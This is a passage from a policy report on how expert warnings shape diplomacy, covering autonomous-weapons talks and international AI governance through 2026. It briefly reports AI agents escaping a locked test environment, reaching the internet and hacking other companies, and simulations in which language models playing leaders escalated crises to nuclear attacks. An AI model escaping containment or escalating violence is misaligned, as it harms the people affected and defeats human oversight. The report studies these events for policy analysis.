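Officials who ran the conference defended the outcome. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. Project Ploughshares offers some support for their view, observing that weaker agreements preceded all six of the treaties it studied and that the Chemical Weapons Convention took 25 years to negotiate. But the states that blocked a mandate in 2026 can block a protocol in 2028 under the same rule, and by then their armies will have had two more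 years to become dependent on the weapons.

### Routes outside the CCW

Campaigners have sought bans outside the CCW before. After its members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one separately, and they signed it in Ottawa in 1997. Norway led a similar process that banned cluster munitions in 2008.

A second route to a treaty is through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus, and it set up the talks that produced the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons. If support for a treaty were similar, it would easily win a two-thirds majority.

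Governments could also settle for a political declaration. The CCW's 2016 review conference failed to deal with the use of explosive weapons in towns, so Ireland hosted separate talks. In 2022, more than eighty states, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding declaration.

A treaty made by these routes would probably lack the states that matter most. Support for rules on autonomous weapons long ago passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of the world's states, but the critical states oppose them. The mine ban, which also lacks critical states, had some influence on the United States while mines were not badly needed, but lost members once they were. The United States never joined, yet it almost stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, which looks like the pressure to conform that the theory predicts. Then in 2024 it sent some to Ukraine. The next year Finland,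 Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

A separate treaty would therefore be a poor substitute for American and Russian agreement, but it would still have some use. It could bind dozens of countries that will otherwise buy autonomous weapons, and later American and Russian governments could join it. It would do less about criminals and armed groups. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that almost anyone can buy or build some of these weapons.

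### Which arguments change people's minds

Campaigners often say that the public agrees with them, and ordinary polls support this claim. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55% of about 1,000 Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26% favoured them. Around the start of 2021 the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries and found that 61% opposed using the weapons and 21% supported it.

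Such polls do not show whether people would still oppose autonomous weapons after hearing a good counter-argument. To test that, researchers run survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. People hear both arguments in wartime, so a majority against the weapons in peacetime could easily disappear.

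An experiment on the nuclear ban treaty had broadly similar results. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons surveyed about 1,200 Americans and found that roughly two-thirds supported joining the treaty, contrary to their government's policy. Support was lower among people who had read criticisms of the treaty.

The evidence on endorsements by experts is less direct. Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders tested how statements from experts and politicians affected public opinion on a range of international issues. They found that expert information could change opinion where the public was not already divided by party, but on divided issues people were influenced more by which party was speaking. If this holds for weapons, scientists have the most influence before a ban becomes a partisan issue.

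Experiments like these can easily miss a modest effect. With 1,000 people in five equal groups, for example, two groups have to differ by about ten percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Researchers also usually record people's answers minutes after they have read a paragraph, whereas a campaign needs people to hold the opinion for years and to care enough to contact their representatives about it.

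Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who favour regulation, think the campaign relied on the wrong argument. Campaigners put much of their effort into arguing that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That may be true of today's machines, but if they improve, it becomes an argument for using them. In 2019 Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to put human dignity first. On this view, it is wrong to let an algorithm decide to kill a person even if it never makes a mistake, because nobody has considered the victim as a human being.

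In 2021 they added that the campaign had copied the methods of earlier ones too closely. A treaty can name an object such as a land mine or a blinding laser, but autonomy is a way of operating, and the same drone may operate autonomously on one flight and not on the next. They thought a duty to keep human control over targeting would suit the problem better than a ban on a category of weapon.

Their first criticism has held up. The American claim that precise machines could spare civilians answers the argument about civilians but not the one about dignity. The ICRC's Hinds made the same distinction in 2026, calling the decision to kill a moral line and "not something that you can fix with better technology". Ipsos also found that about two-thirds of those opposed gave the view that machines should not be allowed to kill as a reason. Still, dignity is hard to write into a treaty, and a sceptic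 can ask how much dignity there is in being killed by a shell fired from twenty kilometres away. The dignity argument is also unlikely to persuade a government that fears losing a war. The experts who helped to win the ban on blinding lasers also appealed to self-interest, arguing that the weapons would soon spread to others.

### What publicity can cost

A public campaign has to be short and vivid, which tempts experts to present the worst case as the expected one, whereas private advisers can give a range and explain their doubts. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down students and politicians, and showed it to delegates in Geneva. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, objected that governments would develop defences and that terrorists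 were unlikely to get such drones in those numbers. The film looks less fanciful now, after the drone war in Ukraine, and experts and their critics often cannot tell in advance which warnings are exaggerated.

Overstated warnings also make later ones less useful. In the earlier example, one technology in five is dangerous, and control is worthwhile only if more than 40% of the experts' warnings are correct. If experts warn about every dangerous technology and a tenth of the harmless ones, 71% of their warnings are correct, and a government should act on them. If they still warn about every dangerous technology but also about half of the harmless ones, only 33% are correct, and the government would do better to ignore them.

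Publicity can also tie a scientific question to party politics. Sagan presented nuclear winter together with a proposal for deep cuts in weapons, while Reagan's opponents were campaigning for a nuclear freeze. Conservative writers attacked both the science and the policy. In 1984 three prominent physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend Reagan's missile defence plan, and it also became a base for attacks on nuclear winter. After that, people's views on nuclear winter tended to match how they voted, and new calculations persuaded few people on either side.

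The last danger is that a warning can advertise the weapon. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. The signatories of the 2015 letter ran a similar risk with governments. People who want a ban call a weapon a third revolution in warfare to convey the danger, but the same description may persuade a general to get it first.

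Nuclear winter had the opposite implication, because a country that launched a successful first strike might starve even if nobody fired back. Soviet and American officers had no reason to want this effect. Experts can often choose which kind of fact to publicise. With autonomous weapons, it is safer to publicise how they might fail their owners, by attacking the wrong troops or starting a war that nobody ordered, than how many people they could kill.

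## Expert warnings and diplomacy on artificial intelligence

The campaign against autonomous weapons concerned one use of AI, but many AI researchers worry more about general-purpose systems, which can write software, advise a biologist or operate a computer unsupervised. They fear that people will use such systems to make weapons or attack computer networks, or that the systems will escape human control. They have publicly warned governments since 2023. Governments responded quickly by the standards of earlier cases, holding their first summit on the subject less than eight months after the first widely signed letter.

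It is harder to tell which official acts happened because of the warnings. Sometimes there is a record of the connection, such as a commission or an official's own explanation. Often, people outside the government know only that an expert gave a warning and the government later acted.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and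 Anthropic.

The May statement contained no specific policy proposal, which made it easy to sign and easy for politicians to quote. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in June that he would host a summit on AI safety, and he quoted the statement in a speech a week before the summit opened. He used the statement to justify the summit, but it may not have given him the idea, because he had met the heads of the same three companies six days before it was published.

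At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI. It recognised that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, but it set no limits.

### Summits and scientific panels

The governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead an international review of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The link between experts and an official act is clear here, but it was the governments that prompted the experts' work. Like the ozone assessment of 1986, the review has authors from many countries. They do not recommend policies.

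Later summits moved away from the subject. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. France called its February 2025 meeting an "Action" summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India called its February 2026 meeting an "Impact" summit. Shaw and colleagues think the breadth of these meetings has become a weakness, because participants can overlook nuclear and biological dangers in a general conversation about innovation and responsible use.

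The United Nations moved more slowly. In September 2024 an expert body appointed by the secretary-general recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Member states endorsed both ideas within days in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's forty members serve as individuals and may not examine military uses of AI. In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

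ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, reported that a plan for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks was launched in Geneva on 6 July. Its backers want states to agree on which risks are extreme, test powerful models before release and keep a register of dangerous incidents. They also suggest that countries without AI companies use their purchasing power and minerals to bargain for safer models. This would give poorer states some influence over a technology they mostly buy from others.

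### Chinese and Western scientists

The American physicists of 1946 had no Soviet counterparts who could explain their plan to Stalin. AI scientists have tried to avoid that problem. In October 2023 Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, helped host the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England. When the group met in Beijing the following March, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The group met again in Venice and Shanghai.

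Researchers at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts on both sides had recommended a similar commitment, but the public record does not show that either leader took the idea from them, and both had an obvious reason of their own to want leaders to make that decision.

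The unofficial talks have continued alongside the official ones. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts met at Brookings in October 2026 to discuss how a new dialogue between the two governments should work.

### Asilomar again, April 2026

On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 experts from universities, governments, American national laboratories and AI companies to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. They met near the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975.

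Shaw and colleagues, all affiliated with the center, wrote that people had concentrated too much on human extinction and on the "bomb in a cave", in which terrorists use AI to build a nuclear weapon from scratch. Software cannot supply terrorists with uranium or a precision workshop. But it might help a technically advanced government overcome an obstacle in its weapons programme, or convince leaders in a crisis that they had a brief advantage and should use it. In biology the material obstacles are smaller, especially now that some laboratories run experiments for remote customers.

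The organisers later released seven principles:

- AI must protect human survival.
- People must keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Rules for AI must support nonproliferation and strategic stability.
- AI developers must help to anticipate risks.
- Those who use AI to monitor and verify agreements must do so responsibly and ethically.
- The whole world must have a part in governing AI.
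- AI must not enable disinformation, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

Most of these are too general for anyone to tell when a government has broken them. The second is the most useful because it concerns one narrow use, and it has some experimental support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results, and better reasoning did not help. Simulations are a poor guide to what a general would let a model decide, but these results give governments a reason to keep such decisions for themselves.

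The first diplomatic test came at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft and then failed to agree on a final document. The organisers of the Asilomar process plan a second meeting in April 2027, with the UN's disarmament research institute as a partner. They report that several leading AI companies and several states support the process, but admit that most participants so far already believed AI would shape global security.

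### Three shocks and a letter

On 7 April 2026, the day before the Asilomar meeting, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts these events and says the Mythos disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

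The escape in July was a warning event, as this report uses the term. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter was presumably in preparation before OpenAI disclosed the escape, so the escape probably did more to draw attention to the letter than to prompt it.

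*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs similarly prepare a proposal before a policy window opens. The blogger thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without such groundwork, governments would later be unable to coordinate or would have to use much worse methods. He also quoted OpenAI's endorsement, which accepted that the world might one day need to "pace the rate of AI advancement".

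### Trump and Xi

On 14 September President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At talks in Manhattan six days later, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

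Xi arrived in Washington that week. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In the Chinese account, however, Xi told Trump that the two sides could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). By 26 September both governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

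*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The American text, however, uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text says "AI".

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government has explained publicly who would answer the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments might also have disagreed about whether the escape in July warranted one. It harmed American companies and OpenAI contained it, so an American official might reasonably have decided that it did not concern China, while a Chinese official might have wanted to know at once.

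In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said its language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese scientists had been giving similar warnings for years, but nobody has shown that those warnings influenced the essay. China also has a strategic reason to favour caution, because it is behind in advanced chips and would lose less than the United States if everyone slowed down.

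Trump's language was also changing. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November he told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

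Bessent described a more specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to violate, because a general who orders an attack is "involved" even if drones then choose every target. The United States could therefore accept it while its diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

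| Warning or proposal | Later official act | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Sunak quoted the statement, but had met the company heads earlier |
| UN advisory body's report, 2024 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Documented: states adopted its recommendations |
| Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos, April 2026 | US controls on the release of models, June 2026 | Axios reports that one prompted the other |
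| Asilomar principle on nuclear weapons, 2026 | Trump and Xi on military AI, November 2026 | Sequence only, and a similar understanding dates from 2024 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Sequence only |

The links between expert warnings and diplomacy are clearest where governments created a panel or commissioned a report. They are weakest where the leaders of the two most important countries, the United States and China, spoke about limits, partly because the archives are closed. Historians needed decades to learn how little Soviet records revealed about Pugwash, and they have not yet seen what Trump's or Xi's advisers wrote.

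### Voluntary, national and international measures

On 29 September 2026, three days after the announcement with China, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord came two months after the employees' letter but does not provide what the letter asked for, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but cannot slow down its competitors.

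National measures can be stronger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. In the United States, a June executive order described government access to new models before release as voluntary. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. National measures are also easy to undo. In 2023 Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

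International measures are the weakest. The only binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention of 2024. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project in Geneva, reports 44 signatories. The treaty requires them to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how powerful a model may become and largely leaves out national security. The dialogue between China and the United States is an agreement to talk. Their incident channel is an early form of a duty to notify, but it lacks the details needed to make notification obligatory.

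Experts expected roughly that order. Those surveyed by Ebner and colleagues thought incident reporting, training for officials and a shared vocabulary of risks were the most feasible near-term steps, because none requires a state to reveal sensitive details.

### Are AI researchers an epistemic community?

Haas's definition requires shared values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. AI researchers as a profession do not meet it.

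These experts disagree most about causes. Many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" think that AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI, making progress too fast for anyone to supervise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take seriously that AI could automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

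The two views lead to different policies. If organisations set the pace, there will probably be many small failures before a large one, and governments can learn from them. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore want institutional reform, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. If AI can rapidly improve itself, the time between the first serious warning and the disaster may be too short to build anything, so the means of slowing down must already exist. A government unsure who is right could pursue both policies, since stronger hospitals and computer networks would be useful in either case. But if the more worried researchers are correct, it would still need a means of slowing down.

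AI researchers also lack an agreed test of danger. Atmospheric chemists all accepted measurements of chlorine, even when they argued about the ozone hole. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that methods for examining the inside of a model do not yet give conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. Companies also own much of the best evidence, so other scientists cannot always repeat the work.

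Policy aims differ as well. In the same summer as "Pacing the Frontier", other people in the industry signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. No government can recall such a model after its release, so it is difficult to support both unlimited release and a reliable way of slowing down.

A smaller network comes closer to Haas's definition. Its members work on the *International AI Safety Report*, the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and the Asilomar process. They mostly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that independent testing should guide policy and that governments should prepare limits early. Some have also made sacrifices after changing their minds, as Haas would expect. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about dangers he had thought were distant.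 But this network does not represent the whole field, and an official who wants the opposite view can easily find a famous AI scientist who holds it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his plan the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry getting rules that serve its own interests.

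The charge is plausible because many costs of regulation do not depend on a company's size. If audits and testing cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $100 million spends half. The large company can support such a rule sincerely and still gain from it. Willison also quotes Amodei calling for a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's products whether or not it improved safety, although the company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

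One reply is that rules could apply only to the most powerful models, which would exempt most startups. Another is that the proposed rules would hurt the companies that propose them. Suppose Anthropic reaches some level of ability four months before both an American rival and a Chinese one, and American law makes each American company pause for three months at that level. Anthropic would keep its four-month lead over the American rival, which also has to pause, but its lead over the Chinese company would shrink to one month. A purely selfish leader might accept such a law at home, but would want China to adopt it too. Amodei's support for the law is therefore weak evidence about his motives, since an honest person and a calculating one could both favour it.

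Employees have sometimes opposed what looked profitable. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the armed forces use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to replace it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand of their staff urged both companies to keep limits of their own. The letter is better evidence of independence than "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories risked little because several of their employers supported it.

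The suspicion is common even among people who want regulation. The experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues trusted companies the least and academic researchers the most among the groups involved in governing AI. They also thought researchers lacked the power to shape the outcome.

But a rule isn't wrong just because a company would benefit from it. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the limits were still needed. Governments could protect themselves by having outsiders check the evidence and by writing rules that smaller firms can afford. They should also listen more closely when a company reveals something embarrassing, as OpenAI did in July, than when it recommends a law.

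### What makes early agreement easier or harder

Two features of AI should make an international agreement easier. Few organisations can build the most advanced models, and most of them are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover much of the danger. Training the models also takes costly computing centres that are hard to hide.

Both advantages may fade as methods improve. In July 2026, the backers of the Global Compact suggested that states treat a model as high-risk if its training took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic disclosed that December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared. The proposed threshold would have missed these models.

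Limits on AI are harder to accept because the technology has civilian value. States gave up missiles on the seabed without losing anything their citizens used. More than a billion people now use AI, and companies fund their next models by selling their current ones. Private companies also control the technology, so a government has to make its own industry comply before it can promise anything to a rival.

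Verification is difficult for reasons beyond dual-use technology, and Daley argues that the obstacles reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage gives inspectors less data, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the other country, some of whom already dislike the agreement, use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it helps inspectors not only to find a hidden training run but also to work out from ordinary records how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are.

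Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only the answer to the agreed question and lets the monitored state check what inspectors have learned. Researchers have managed this for a few limited tasks, but not against a hostile government. Inspectors would also need to compare records at least every few weeks for the agreement to give any warning. If a training run takes three months and they check only twice a year, they may not discover the run until its owner has finished and copied the model.

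Rivalry could defeat even a well-designed scheme, because a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn the other. American officials have sent mixed signals. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said in an interview that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but also that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

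This may be why an incident channel came first, since neither country has to slow its AI development to use one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on what counts as an incident without settling anything about chips.
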